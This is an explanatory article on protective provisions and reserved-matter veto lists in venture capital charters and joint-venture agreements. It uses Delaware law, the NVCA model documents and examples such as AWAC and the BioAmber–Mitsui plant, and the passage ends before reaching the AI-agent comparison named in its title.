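# Protective provisions and reserved matters: veto lists in venture capital and joint-venture agreements, and their use as a model for AI agents

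## What is a protective provision, and why is a share of the votes not enough?

A protective provision is a clause that forbids a company to take certain listed actions without the consent of its preferred shareholders. These clauses are used in venture capital, the business of buying stakes, usually minority stakes, in young and risky companies. They are usually in the company's charter, its publicly filed founding document. The list typically includes selling the company and issuing shares that would rank ahead of the investor's own. Joint ventures, businesses that two or more companies own together, have lists of the same kind. In joint ventures, and in British practice generally, lawyers call each listed action a reserved matter. The term "veto list" covers both, and the "veto holder" is the investor or partner whose consent is needed.

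A veto holder is normally also a shareholder with votes in proportion to its shares, but those votes give it less power than a newcomer might expect. The details below come mostly from Delaware law, because Delaware is generally the preferred state of incorporation for venture-backed companies, according to the notes in the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) model charter, the *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*.

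### Owners, directors and managers

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise. Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect directors, who together form the board. Under the *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the business or directs the managers who do. The managers, from the chief executive down, make the daily decisions.

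The Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter allows a charter to limit the directors' powers and to require a larger vote for any corporate action than the statute does. Veto lists rely on that permission. Some also appear in a shareholders' agreement, which is a contract among the shareholders, often with the company as a party, and is separate from the charter. According to Startup Company Lawyer, a lawyer's blog on venture financing, Delaware companies usually put the preferred shareholders' vetoes in the charter and put vetoes that an investor's director exercises at board level in a separate agreement. The lawyer Peter C. Blasier likewise writes that protective provisions are usually in the charter and sometimes also in the stockholders' agreement.

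Founders and employees usually hold common stock, or ordinary shares. Venture investors usually hold preferred stock, which has rights that rank ahead of the common. The most important is the liquidation preference, a sum that preferred shareholders receive from a sale or winding-up of the company before common shareholders get anything. Venture preferred stock is normally also convertible, so holders can exchange it for common stock when that would pay more.

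The owners in a joint venture are typically established businesses, who often set up a new company and divide its shares between them. If two partners hold 50% each, neither can outvote the other, and the danger is deadlock, where one partner refuses to agree to a decision that needs both. If the split is 70 to 30, the smaller partner is in much the same position as a venture investor.

### An example company

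An investor pays $5 million for 2.5 million shares of convertible preferred stock, at $2 a share. Founders and staff hold 7.5 million shares of common stock. Each preferred share converts into one common share and carries one vote, so the investor has 25% of the votes. The share price values the whole company at $20 million. The investor has a non-participating liquidation preference of $5 million, so it takes either that amount or what its shares would receive as common stock, but not both.

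The NVCA model charter expresses this as the greater of two amounts, the original purchase price (or an agreed multiple of it) and the as-converted payment. Leaving aside debts and the costs of a sale, the money divides like this:

| Sale price | Preference | 25% of the price | Investor receives | Common stock receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million | $5 million | $1.5 million | $5 million | $1 million |
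| $20 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| $40 million | $5 million | $10 million | $10 million | $30 million |

The investor does better by keeping its preference in a $6 million sale and by converting in a $40 million sale. The two options pay the same at $20 million. Between $5 million and $20 million, the investor receives $5 million whatever the price, so the two sides may not want the same sale.

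### What 75% of the votes can do

If the founders and staff vote together, their 75% can fill every board seat, because shareholders elect directors by plurality under the Delaware Code's default rule. Investors therefore bargain for a charter right to elect their own director, whom only their class of shares can remove without cause. But the board acts by majority. Venture Hacks, an advice site for founders, gives the example of a board with two directors for the common stock and one for the preferred, where the two common directors can outvote the investors' director. According to the same site, preferred shareholders usually hold 20% to 40% after the first big venture round, so the example company is not unusual.

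Delaware law does require a shareholder vote on some decisions. These include a merger (Delaware Code, subchapter *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion*), a sale of all or substantially all the assets or a dissolution (subchapter *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*), and a change to the charter (subchapter *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*). The ordinary procedure is similar for all four. The board approves the step, and then holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares must approve it too. Founders and staff have 75% of those shares, so they can outvote the investor on every one of these decisions. The votes protect shareholders against directors, but they don't protect a minority of shareholders against the majority.

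The default class vote comes closer to a veto. A charter amendment that would adversely change the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of a class of shares needs the approval of a majority of that class, voting separately. The founders therefore cannot amend the charter to remove the investor's $5 million preference, or a veto list that the charter gives to the preferred stock, over the investor's objection. The class also votes separately on a change in its par value or in the number of its shares that the company may issue, although the charter can remove the vote on the number of shares.

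That protection is narrow. Fox Corporation, a media company with voting and non-voting common stock, amended its charter to shield its officers from some damages claims. The Delaware courts ruled that the amendment did not change a power, preference or special right of the non-voting class, so that class had no separate vote. The statute's list of triggers also omits the creation of a new class that ranks ahead of an old one. Suppose the example company sells such a class to a second investor, with a $5 million preference of its own. If the company is then sold for $6 million, the new investor takes $5 million and the first investor takes $1 million, even though the first investor's terms have not changed.

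Many other decisions need no shareholder vote. Under the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, directors may issue any shares that the charter has authorised and nobody has yet taken up. They set the price, and absent actual fraud their judgment of what the company received for the shares is conclusive. Existing shareholders have no right to buy into the new issue unless the charter grants it. If the board had 10 million spare common shares and sold them cheaply to the founders, the investor's stake would fall from 25% to 12.5%, unless an anti-dilution clause adjusted its conversion rate. Many venture investors will not let a company authorise a significant number of spare common shares, according to a note in the NVCA charter. The cap matters because once the authorised shares run out, the company must amend its charter to issue more, and that requires a vote. A Delaware company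 needs a shareholder vote to raise money only when it has run out of authorised shares of the right kind, so Venture Hacks goes too far in writing that raising money requires one.

Dividends are a less obvious gap. Directors may pay them out of surplus, which is net assets minus the company's legal capital. For shares with a par value, that capital can be as little as the total par value, which is $1,000 for the example company's 10 million shares at $0.0001 each. Nearly all of the investor's $5 million could therefore count as surplus the day after the investment. If the directors paid a $4 million dividend equally across all the shares, the founders and staff would receive $3 million. The liquidation preference would not stop this, because nobody has sold or wound up the company.

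Under the Delaware Code, a board may also pledge all the company's assets to a lender without a shareholder vote, and if the company defaults, the lender can sell those assets without one. Some acquisitions don't need a vote either. By default, the board's approval is enough for a merger if the company survives with its charter and existing shares unchanged and issues new common stock equal to no more than 20% of what was already outstanding.

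British law requires a larger majority for some of the largest decisions. Under the Companies Act 2006, changing a company's articles of association, which serve much the same purpose as a charter, takes a special resolution, which needs at least 75% of the votes. Shareholders also need a special resolution if they choose to wind up the company voluntarily. A shareholder with more than 25% can therefore block either decision. The example investor has exactly 25% and cannot, because the founders and staff hold the other 75%. The directors generally decide on ordinary borrowing, hiring and trading.

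### Why directors' duties do not close the gap

Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its shareholders when they use these powers, as *The Delaware Way*, an article on the state's corporate law website, explains. If most of the board has a conflicting interest in a deal, the directors will generally have to show a court that the deal was entirely fair. Venture Hacks argues for vetoes with examples such as selling the company to a founder's cousin for $1 or issuing an enormous number of shares to the founders. An investor could sue over either and would have a good case, so the law already provides some protection against such abuses.

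The investor is more exposed to honest decisions that turn out badly. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess directors who have no conflict of interest and who act in good faith and with due care, even if their decision proves unwise. If a board borrows heavily to enter a new market and fails, the investor loses its money even though the board may have wronged nobody. A veto would have let the investor block the plan beforehand without proving anything about the directors' conduct.

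Some investors also argue that a board seat doesn't replace a veto, because their director must serve the company as a whole, including the people who hold the other class of stock. In the example Venture Hacks gives, managers want to accept an offer for the company and the board defers to them, but the investor thinks the company could become the best investment in its portfolio. The investor's director votes for the sale, as duty requires, and the investor then vetoes it as a shareholder. Venture Hacks objects that investors should use vetoes to protect themselves from unfair treatment, not to serve their fund's other interests, and that a blanket veto is far out of proportion to the stock behind it. The complaint about proportion is hard to deny, since 25% of the shares can stop what 75% want. But a clause that simply requires consent contains no test of fairness, so an investor who refuses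 for selfish reasons is still within its wording, and a founder who wants a narrower veto has to negotiate one.

### Blocking and initiating

A veto list lets its holder stop a listed action but not start one. If a buyer offers $40 million for the example company and the founders want to accept, an investor with a veto over sales can refuse and hold out for more. If the investor wants its $10 million and the founders would rather carry on, the veto doesn't help the investor, because there is no sale to block.

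In Delaware, even a majority of the shareholders cannot initiate a charter amendment. The board has to propose it, and shareholders may only approve or reject it, as a corporate-law text on Open Casebook stresses. Mergers also have to begin with the board. A majority can normally get around this by replacing the directors with ones who will propose what it wants, but an investor with 25% of the votes and a veto list cannot.

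A minority holder who wants to start something needs a different kind of right. For example, the Delaware Code allows stock that the company must buy back at the holder's option. It also gives a right of this kind to the shareholders of a joint-venture corporation when there are only two and each owns 50%. If they cannot agree on whether to end the venture, either may ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to end it, unless the charter or a written agreement between them rules this out. The court may then dissolve the company unless they report an agreed plan within three months and its completion within a year.

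Negotiators sometimes mix the two powers. A founder who commented on the Venture Hacks article described a prospective investor who wanted a veto over new partners and new capital. He also wanted the right to find and choose the investors in every later round, leaving the founders only a veto over his choices. The first demand was for a broad protective provision, but the second would have given him a large part of the managers' job.

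The power to block can still be valuable, because a company in a hurry will pay for consent. Another commenter recalled selling a stake to a corporate investor in 1994 and overlooking a seniority clause in a long list of investor rights. Soon afterwards, venture capitalists offered $3.8 million for 38% of the company. The corporate investor would not give up its seniority, and the closing stalled for four weeks until the founder bought its agreement with cheap warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) over a further 10%. In this one founder's account, the investor was paid for its consent even though it had no power to raise the money or choose who supplied it.

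## Which actions does a venture investor's list cover, and how is each item drafted?

Lawyers for American venture investors and founders commonly start from the model documents of NVCA, the industry's trade association, according to Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates to the Model Legal* (2025). The veto list, section 3.3 of the model charter, has ten items, with blanks for the numbers and square brackets around wording that the two sides may keep or delete. Terms vary widely with the company's stage and the kind of investor (Morgan Lewis, *What’s New in the NVCA Model Legal Documents*, 2024), so a real list may be shorter or longer.

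The wording discussed here is from the September 2023 edition of the NVCA charter. NVCA issued its newest edition in October 2025, but none of the changes that Foley & Lardner describes concerns the veto list, and the October 2025 voting agreement still refers to the protective provisions as section 3.3 of the charter (NVCA, 2025).

The same opening words apply to all ten items: the company may not "effect" a listed act, directly or indirectly, without the consent of the "Requisite Holders", meaning holders of an agreed percentage of the preferred stock. The word "effect" lets the board discuss and approve a deal before it asks the investors. In 2020 NVCA added words that also forbade the company to "consent to" a sale. It later deleted them because a board must often approve a deal before shareholders can vote on it, and that approval might have broken the clause.

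### Selling the company and changing its charter

The first item on the list bars the company from winding itself up, merging, or going through a "deemed liquidation event" without the investor's consent. That is the charter's term for a sale that triggers the liquidation preference as a winding-up would. The example company shows why an investor wants this veto. In a $12 million sale, the founders and staff would take $7 million, which may be more than they ever expected. The investor would only get its $5 million back and may prefer to wait for a better offer.

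The wording also covers mergers in which nobody sells anything, conversions into another kind of entity, and moves to another jurisdiction. NVCA explains in a note that some transactions have no economic substance and serve only to strip the preferred stock of its terms. An investor that cannot get a veto over sales can still ask for this part, using NVCA's alternative wording, which covers every merger except a deemed liquidation event. If the founders find even that too broad, NVCA advises the investor to insist at least on banning deals that convert or change the preferred stock except as the charter provides.

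This item restrains the company, not its shareholders. A buyer who purchases shares directly from the founders has not necessarily made a deal with the company, so the veto may not apply. Investors address that risk in a separate contract, the right of first refusal and co-sale agreement. Baker Donelson's *NVCA Revises Model Forms Post-Moelis Ruling* explains that this agreement restricts transfers by key shareholders. A right of first refusal lets its holder buy the shares before an outsider does, and a co-sale right lets its holder join the sale.

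The next item requires the investor's consent for changes to the charter or the bylaws, which are the company's internal rules on matters such as meetings. Delaware law already gives the investor's class a vote on charter amendments that adversely change its rights. The model item adds the bylaws and, in its broad form, covers any amendment. A company's name is in the first article of its charter, so under the broad form even a name change needs the investor's consent. Optional words narrow the item to changes that adversely affect the preferred stock. Like the class vote, the narrowed item generally would not cover the creation of a higher-ranking class, so NVCA covers new shares separately.

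### New shares

The item on new shares bars the company from creating, issuing or reclassifying any stock without consent. Optional words exempt stock that ranks below the preferred, so the board can issue common stock without consent while the investor can still block, for example, a new class with a $5 million preference ahead of its own. If those words are left out, the company would, on a literal reading, need consent each time an employee exercised an option.

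Another optional phrase covers promises to issue shares. It matters for convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and SAFEs (simple agreements for future equity, under which an investor pays now for shares issued later). If those shares could rank equal to or above the existing preferred stock, the company needs consent when it signs the note or SAFE. NVCA supplies an exception for parties who don't want this. The model charter also gives the board no power to create a new series of preferred stock by itself, a power NVCA regards as unusual in a venture-backed company.

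A separate item covers the number of shares the company is authorised to issue. It has the same optional exemption for junior stock, which includes common stock. A drafter who keeps the exemption may therefore let the founders increase the authorised common stock with an ordinary shareholder vote, which they would win with their 75%. This is easy to miss because the item explicitly names common stock.

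With both exemptions in place, the list does not stop the board from selling 10 million cheap common shares to the founders and halving the investor's 25% stake. NVCA handles this mainly by giving investors a right to buy new shares. Under NVCA's *[Amended and Restated] Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025), a company that wants to sell new shares must first offer them to its major investors, those holding more than an agreed number of shares. Each has 20 days to buy its proportion. Investors who buy their full proportion get ten more days to buy what the others left. The company then has 90 to 120 days to sell the rest to anyone, at a price no lower and on terms no better for the buyer. The example investor could buy 2.5 million of the 10 million shares and stay at 25%, paying the same price as the founders. In practice the parties often negotiate who gets what and waive the right, according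 to an NVCA note, but having it strengthens the investors' bargaining position.

This right to buy does not cover shares issued under an approved staff plan, and those shares don't trigger an anti-dilution adjustment either. The list therefore has an optional item that bars the company from adopting a staff share plan, or adding shares to one, without the approval of the "Requisite Directors", a board majority that may have to include the investors' own directors. If the example company created a plan with 2.5 million shares and issued them all, the investor would fall from 25% to 20%. Once a pool is approved, managers can make individual grants from it without asking the investors again. Some investors also want a fixed cap on the number of plan shares that are exempt from the anti-dilution adjustment.

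### Dividends, buybacks and debt

The item on dividends and buybacks would have stopped the example board from paying out $4 million the day after the investment. It exempts payments on the preferred stock that the charter authorises, and dividends on common stock paid only in more common stock, since those take no cash out of the company. The company may also buy back shares from departing staff for no more than they paid. If an engineer who paid $500 for 50,000 shares resigns, the company can buy them back for $500 without consent, but it would need consent to pay her the investor's price of $2 a share, or $100,000. An optional exception lets the Requisite Directors approve other payments.

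Borrowing hurts the investor in a different way, because lenders are paid before any shareholder. If the example company owes $3 million when a buyer pays $6 million for it, the lenders get $3 million and the investor gets the remaining $3 million, which is $2 million less than its preference. The common shareholders get nothing.

NVCA's debt clause covers debt securities such as notes, other borrowing, guarantees of someone else's debt, and liens, which are claims over particular assets that secure a debt. It also applies to subsidiaries. Waxman, Goldman and Thiret (2018) explain in *Smarter, Faster, Stronger* that the clause covered only debt securities until 2018. They expected the extension to cause controversy because it would make pledging business assets for even a basic loan much harder.

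The parties can soften the clause with three optional phrases. One is a money threshold. Another exempts anything that the Requisite Directors approve. The last exempts leases of equipment, credit lines from banks and trade payables (unpaid bills from suppliers), and ends with the words "incurred in the ordinary course of business". Suppose the parties set the threshold at $1 million, keep the exemption for leases, credit lines and payables, and leave out director approval. The company then takes these steps in order, except that the last row is an alternative to the one above it:

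| Step | Borrowed money afterwards | Does it need consent? |
|---|---|---|
| The company borrows $700,000 | $700,000 | No |
| It buys $300,000 of parts on 60 days' credit | $700,000 | No |
| Its subsidiary borrows $200,000 | $900,000 | No |
| It pledges all its assets to secure the $700,000 loan | $900,000 | No |
| It borrows another $200,000 | $1.1 million | Yes |
| Or it guarantees a customer's $200,000 loan | $1.1 million | Yes |

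The threshold applies to the group's total borrowing after the new loan, not to the size of that loan, so the company can't avoid the veto by splitting one large loan into several small ones or by borrowing through a subsidiary. Managers have to keep a running total, because a $200,000 loan that is exempt from the veto in March may be subject to it in June.

The company can pledge everything it owns without consent while its borrowing stays under $1 million, because the threshold applies to liens as well as loans and a pledge for an existing loan adds no new debt. An investor who worries about losing the technology to a lender would want every lien to require consent, however little the company has borrowed.

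The model sets no ceiling on the exemption for bank lines of credit, so a $5 million credit line might need no consent even though a $1.1 million note would. This depends largely on whether "in the ordinary course of business" describes all three exempt kinds of debt or only the trade payables, and the sentence can be read either way. The amount a company draws on a credit line is still borrowed money, so it would probably count toward the threshold for the next ordinary loan.

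The exceptions for liens differ from those for debt. They cover liens on property bought with the loan, and liens that the law gives to landlords, mechanics, warehousemen and similar creditors. They don't mention the lien a bank may demand as security for a credit line. Above the threshold, the company may therefore be able to take the credit line without consent but still need consent for the lien. A founder can avoid this by asking for the bank exemption to cover the lien too.

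If the parties restore the phrase on director approval, loan decisions have three levels. The company decides as usual on loans below $1 million. The Requisite Directors can approve a loan above that amount, and if they refuse, the company can still ask the Requisite Holders.

### Subsidiaries and the board

The investor's list is in the parent company's charter, so it does not automatically bind a subsidiary, which has its own. Without an item on subsidiaries, managers could move the best technology into a subsidiary and sell shares in it. The item forbids the company to own only part of a subsidiary, and forbids any subsidiary to issue shares to outsiders. It also covers sales of a subsidiary's shares, and any sale, lease or exclusive licence of substantially all of a subsidiary's assets.

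This item has no money threshold, so even a tiny joint venture in which the example company would hold 60% needs consent. Waxman and colleagues accept that the item preserves the value of the preferred stock by keeping minority owners out of subsidiaries. But they call the 2018 additions on debt and subsidiaries a "double-edged sword", because decisions that a board used to make now need a shareholder vote.

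The optional last item protects the weight of the investor's vote on the board by forbidding changes in the number of directors and in the number of votes each director casts. Under the model charter, the preferred and common shareholders each elect a fixed number of directors, and all shareholders vote together on any remaining seats. If a board with two common directors and one preferred director grew to five, the founders, with their 75%, would fill both new seats. The investor's director would then have one vote in five instead of one in three. Some parties fix the board's size in the voting agreement instead, and NVCA warns that the company will then generally need further votes to change it.

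### What investors' directors decide

Section 3.3 has little on some subjects an investor might expect it to cover. It has no general item on contracts with insiders, although the buyback item would cover a purchase of a founder's shares. It covers staff share plans but not the hiring, dismissal or salary of executives. It also omits an ordinary licence of one patent among many, and a change of business. A change of business would not usually require a charter amendment either, because the model charter lets the company engage in "any lawful act or activity".

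NVCA's 2023 notes refer drafters who want more restrictions to section 5.5 of the Investors' Rights Agreement, which listed further actions that needed the consent of some of the investors' directors. The notes suggest copying some or all of these restrictions into the charter. In the October 2025 agreement, section 5.5 instead covers the protection of directors against legal claims after a merger.

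An optional clause in that agreement requires board approval for any severance arrangement that could cost more than $200,000 for one person, a figure the parties can change. Staff and contractors with access to trade secrets must sign agreements to keep them confidential and to assign rights in their work to the company, and managers cannot waive or alter those agreements without board approval. An ordinary board majority can give either approval, so the investor's director can be outvoted.

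The right to approve the annual budget can give that director more influence. The 2018 edition offered this right to the preferred director as an option, according to Waxman and colleagues. Baker Donelson found that the 2024 edition has a similar approval, which requires a defined vote of the preferred directors. A director who can refuse the budget has some control over hiring, pay and new products, even if no list mentions them.

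Investors have had a reason to prefer the charter since February 2024, when the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down parts of an agreement that required a key shareholder's prior approval for board decisions at Moelis & Co., an investment bank. Pohl and Jwo (2024) wrote in *Changes to Stockholder Consent Rights after Moelis Decision* that venture investors might respond by moving consent rights out of their agreements and into the charter.

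Whether shareholders or directors give consent matters because shareholders may generally vote in their own economic interest, while a director must serve the whole company. Suppose the example company needs a $3 million loan to finish a promising product. The investor, voting as a shareholder, may refuse just because the lender would be repaid before the investor recovers its $5 million. The investor's director must consider whether the loan is good for the company, and may have to approve it.

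NVCA describes director approval as a frequent compromise between a vote of the preferred shareholders and ordinary board approval. Its term "Requisite Directors" means the board's approval, and optional wording in brackets adds that this must include the approval of the preferred directors or a majority of them. If the founders negotiate that wording away, the term requires only ordinary board approval.

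If a listed item has this exception, the director's refusal isn't necessarily final. When the board approves a new staff plan by two votes to one, with the preferred director against, the company can still ask the preferred shareholders for consent. That won't often help if one fund both appointed the director and owns most of the preferred stock. If several funds hold the stock, the others may consent.

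### Whose consent counts

The example company has one preferred shareholder, who holds the veto, but a second financing changes that. Suppose a new investor buys 4 million preferred shares with the same conversion rate as the first investor's 2.5 million. In its model agreements, NVCA defines the Requisite Holders as the holders of a majority, or some higher percentage, of all the preferred stock voting together. The new investor has 61.5% of that stock. If the charter requires a simple majority, the new investor alone decides whether to consent, and the first investor loses its veto without selling any shares. If the charter requires 65%, neither investor can give consent without the other, so each has a veto.

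The count is "as-converted", so each preferred share counts as the number of common shares it would turn into. Anti-dilution adjustments can therefore shift control of the list. The first investor's shares convert at $2, the price it paid. Suppose the company later sold stock at a lower price, which cut that conversion price to $1 but left the second investor's unchanged. The first investor's 2.5 million shares would then count as 5 million out of 9 million, or 56%, and it could decide alone under a simple-majority rule.

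An investor who doesn't want to depend on these sums can ask for a separate list for its own series, which is usually the class of preferred stock issued in one financing round. For example, a charter in a 2019 share-offering filing, reproduced on CapEdge, has a list for the Series A preferred stock alone, and the company needs the consent of a majority of that series to take any action on it. A series list protects early investors from later and larger ones, but it also creates one more party who can hold up a deal that everyone else wants. NVCA's notes indicate that investors are more likely to go without a veto over a sale of the company when the vote is by series.

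### When the list lapses

The list applies only while an agreed minimum number of preferred shares remains outstanding. In the CapEdge charter, that minimum is 29,938,246 Series A shares. Suppose the example company's minimum is 1 million. If the investor converts 1.6 million of its 2.5 million preferred shares into common stock, 900,000 remain and the whole list lapses. If it instead sells the 1.6 million shares to another fund, the list stays in force because those shares remain outstanding as preferred stock.

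Preferred stock normally converts to common stock when the company goes public, and the vetoes end because no preferred stock remains. The model charter makes conversion compulsory at a "Qualified IPO", an initial public offering that meets agreed conditions. In the 2024 edition, NVCA added an optional trigger for direct listings, in which shares start trading on an exchange without an underwritten sale. Baker Donelson attributes the addition to the growing number of direct listings. Without this trigger, an investor might keep its preferred stock after a direct listing, and therefore its veto over the public company's decisions.

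An investor can also lose its vetoes as a penalty. The model charter includes a "pay-to-play" provision, which converts some or all of an investor's preferred stock into common stock if it does not invest enough in certain later rounds. Foley & Lardner describes a similar optional penalty in the October 2025 stock purchase agreement, for an investor that promises money in instalments and fails to pay one. In either case, the investor loses its liquidation preference on the converted shares as well as its part in the veto.

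### How digital tokens joined the list

The remaining item covers digital tokens, cryptocurrency and other blockchain-based assets. NVCA added it in early 2018, in its first revision of the model documents since 2014. Between those revisions, companies had begun raising money by selling tokens. Waxman and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* estimate that issuers had sold over $6 billion of them since the start of 2017. Juice companies and e-cigarette makers were also trying to profit from the enthusiasm for blockchain, and the maker of Long Island Iced Tea had renamed itself Long Blockchain.

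A token need not be a share or a debt, so a company could arguably have sold tokens without triggering any item on the older list. The investor would still have faced familiar risks, because token buyers might acquire claims on the business that the charter's order of payment didn't cover, and the company might come to depend on a very volatile market. Bitcoin, for example, lost 65% of its value in 50 days around the end of 2017.

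In the 2018 version of the token-sale clause, as Waxman and colleagues describe it, a sale needed the vote of the preferred shareholders. By September 2023, the clause was optional and required only the approval of the Requisite Directors. The 2023 wording is broad, covering advance sales, crowdfunding, tokens issued by a subsidiary, and instruments that convert into tokens. But it binds only the company and its subsidiaries. NVCA notes that some investors fear a manager might launch a token personally, and it suggests a matching promise in the voting agreement or in managers' employment contracts.

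A committee of lawyers maintains the model documents. Since 2017 it has included in-house and outside counsel to venture firms, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Gunderson Partner Ivan Gaviria Advises NVCA on Updated Model Legal Documents* (2018). It now meets about once a year, according to NVCA's *Model Legal Documents*. A new edition does not change charters that companies have already filed. An investor who had used the 2014 list unchanged would have had no veto over tokens during the 2017 boom, and would have gained one later only if the company amended its charter, most likely at its next financing.

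NVCA addresses some new risks with representations instead of vetoes. Representations are statements of fact that the company and the investors make to each other when they sign. NVCA added new ones in October 2025 in response to US restrictions on some investment in foreign technology and some foreign access to sensitive data. A representation suits a question that the parties can answer at signing, such as whether a hostile government controls an investor. It would not have suited the question about tokens, because the concern was what the company might decide to do later.

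## How do joint-venture partners divide decisions, and what happens when they disagree?

A venture investor usually leaves daily business to the founders and wants protection mainly against large changes. Joint-venture partners are often more involved in their company's business. One partner may run the plant, sell the company raw materials or buy its products, which gives it interests in daily operations that the other does not share. Joint-venture veto lists therefore tend to cover more routine decisions, and a veto can hold up something the company needs every year, such as a budget.

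### Shareholders, board and management

Advisers usually divide a joint venture's decisions among three levels, which *Joint Venture Governance* (Bamford, Glover and colleagues, 2022) lists as reserved shareholder matters, board matters and delegations to management. The partners vote on reserved matters themselves, the directors they appoint decide board matters, and managers handle the rest, often up to a spending limit. For example, managers might approve purchases of up to $1 million, the board purchases of up to $10 million, and the partners anything larger.

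A more elaborate scheme governed Alcoa World Alumina and Chemicals (AWAC), a group of companies that mined bauxite and refined it into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Alcoa owned 60% and ran the operations, and an Australian company, Alumina Limited, owned 40%. Under Alcoa's *Amended and Restated Charter of the Strategic Council* (2016), Alcoa appointed three members of a five-member council and Alumina appointed two. Ten matters needed the votes of 80% of the members, or four of the five, so Alcoa could not pass them without at least one of Alumina's members. A simple majority decided everything else, so Alcoa's three members could pass those matters alone.

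An expansion, acquisition, sale or closure was on the list if its price or capital cost was $50 million or more, counting related transactions together. Three $20 million projects would have needed Alumina's agreement under this test only if they were related. A project was also on the list, whatever its cost, if it was likely to change a mine's output by more than 2 million tonnes of bauxite a year, or a refinery's by more than 0.5 million tonnes of alumina.

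Below those levels, Alumina had a right to information. Any single spending request above $10 million went to the council's members when it went to Alcoa's own management, so Alumina could argue against a $30 million project but usually could not stop it. Alcoa could also close a refinery without Alumina's agreement if the refinery's operating cash flow had been negative for two quarters in a row. Financial hedges had no threshold, so even a small currency hedge needed four votes.

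A joint venture's board is rarely neutral. Bamford and colleagues studied 272 venture boards and found that on 80% of them, every director worked for an owner or for the venture. In a 60:40 venture, the larger partner typically appoints three of the five directors, so it can win an ordinary vote.

Partners often expect the directors they appoint to serve their interests, but if the venture is a corporation, this can clash with the directors' duty to the whole company. Bamford and colleagues describe one solution, which is to let the shareholders make the awkward decisions instead. American partners usually form a limited liability company (LLC) rather than a corporation, according to *Joint Ventures* (Bakar, Lear and colleagues, 2025). This gives them another option, because Delaware lets an LLC's owners waive its managers' duties of loyalty and care altogether.

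### What a partner's list adds

A venture investor's charter list mostly leaves out budgets, business plans, senior appointments and contracts with the owners' affiliates, meaning companies under the same control as an owner. BioAmber, which made chemicals from renewable materials, and Mitsui, a Japanese trading company, covered all four in the agreement for their plant in Sarnia, Canada. Mitsui held the smaller stake, 30% until 2016. The agreement between Mitsui and BioAmber divides decisions as follows:

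| Who decides | Main decisions |
|---|---|
| Both partners, but BioAmber alone if they still disagree after 60 days | Annual budget; changes to the business plan; contracts for capital spending; supplies for the plant; the construction contract; hiring, firing and pay of the plant's managers |
| Both partners, with no override | Contracts with either partner or its affiliates; fees paid to BioAmber; borrowing; buying or selling assets for over $500,000; changes to the scope of the business; closing the plant; merger or winding-up |
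| The board, where BioAmber nominates three of five directors | Everything else |

The partners have 30 days to agree on a budget. If they fail, their senior representatives have another 30. If there is still no agreement, BioAmber may approve the budget alone, so Mitsui can delay a budget by about two months but cannot block it.

This also weakens Mitsui's veto over borrowing, because the clause exempts loans included in an approved budget or business plan. Read literally, the clause would let BioAmber put a loan in next year's budget, wait out the 60 days, approve the budget alone and then borrow. The clause on large purchases and sales has a similar exception. A partner in Mitsui's position would want these exceptions to apply only to budgets that both sides had approved.

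A partner needs more than a veto to protect itself from the other's dealings with the venture. Suppose one partner sells electricity to a 50:50 venture and overcharges it. The other partner could have refused to approve the contract, but once it is in force, the venture has to decide whether to sue, and the supplier can vote against suing. Bakar and colleagues advise partners to agree that only the partner unaffiliated with the supplier may exercise the venture's rights under such a contract, including the right to start a claim.

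A partner's right to appoint an executive may depend on the venture's results. DuPont owned 72% of Solae, a soy ingredients company, and Bunge owned 28%. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Small Stake, Big Voice*, Bunge could appoint the chief financial officer as long as Solae came within 80% of its planned operating income and return on investment. If Solae fell short, the board could replace that officer by majority vote.

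Some minority partners have no say over the budget. AWAC's ten matters, for example, did not include it. The boards or owners of the individual companies approved their annual plans and budgets, and Alcoa had to keep Alumina informed while preparing them. Alumina's vetoes applied to particular large projects and transactions.

### Does a larger stake bring more vetoes?

*Who's in Charge?* (2020), a study by the consultancy Ankura, reviewed 30 agreements for 50:50 ventures and checked who had to approve each of 38 decisions. Almost all the ventures required both partners to approve a broad range of decisions. Partners with 50% were more likely to have a veto over budgets, major policies and new partners than those with 40% to 49% in other ventures. Ankura describes the step from 49% to 50% as a major increase in voting power.

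Counting the items on a veto list can understate what a partner can block. In Ankura's sample, 87% of the agreements expressly required both partners to approve a new partner. But admitting a new partner meant amending the agreement, and every agreement required both partners to approve amendments. So the other 13% gave each partner the same veto without listing it.

The MIT Sloan Management Review article covers 55 partners with stakes below 50% and records which of 35 decisions required each partner's approval. For each decision, a logistic regression estimated how the chance of having a veto changed with the size of the stake. The article reports that vetoes and ownership were not correlated. It attributes a partner's vetoes to its bargaining power and to contributions such as technology, brands or government contacts.

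A sample of 55 is too small to show that the size of a partner's stake makes no difference to its vetoes. Suppose that 40% of partners with small stakes had a particular veto, against 60% of partners with larger ones. If the 55 cases were split about evenly between the two groups, a simple test at the study's significance threshold (p < 0.1) would miss that difference more than half the time. The study does count against a very strong link, in which nearly every partner with a 45% stake has a given veto and hardly any partner with a 15% stake does.

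The authors also advise on such deals and say they have served more than 300 ventures with minority partners. Their article urges minority partners to negotiate hard, and the finding suits that advice. Ankura also sells advice on joint ventures. The two reviews may not be independent of each other, since both mention a database of 600 of the largest joint ventures formed since 1990.

Their findings are compatible, because the regressions left out 50:50 ventures. Vetoes could change little between 15% and 45% ownership and still increase sharply at 50%. Even that increase might reflect bargaining power, since a partner strong enough to insist on half the shares can probably insist on an equal say too.

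In September 2016, Alcoa (2016) announced that more matters at AWAC would need 80% of the council, including related-party deals of $50 million or more and all financial hedges. At the same time, the partners agreed to end their litigation in the Delaware Court of Chancery over Alcoa's plan to split into two companies. Alumina owned 40% of AWAC before and after, so the size of its stake cannot explain the additional vetoes. The dispute probably gave Alumina something to trade for them.

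### Losing vetoes as a stake shrinks

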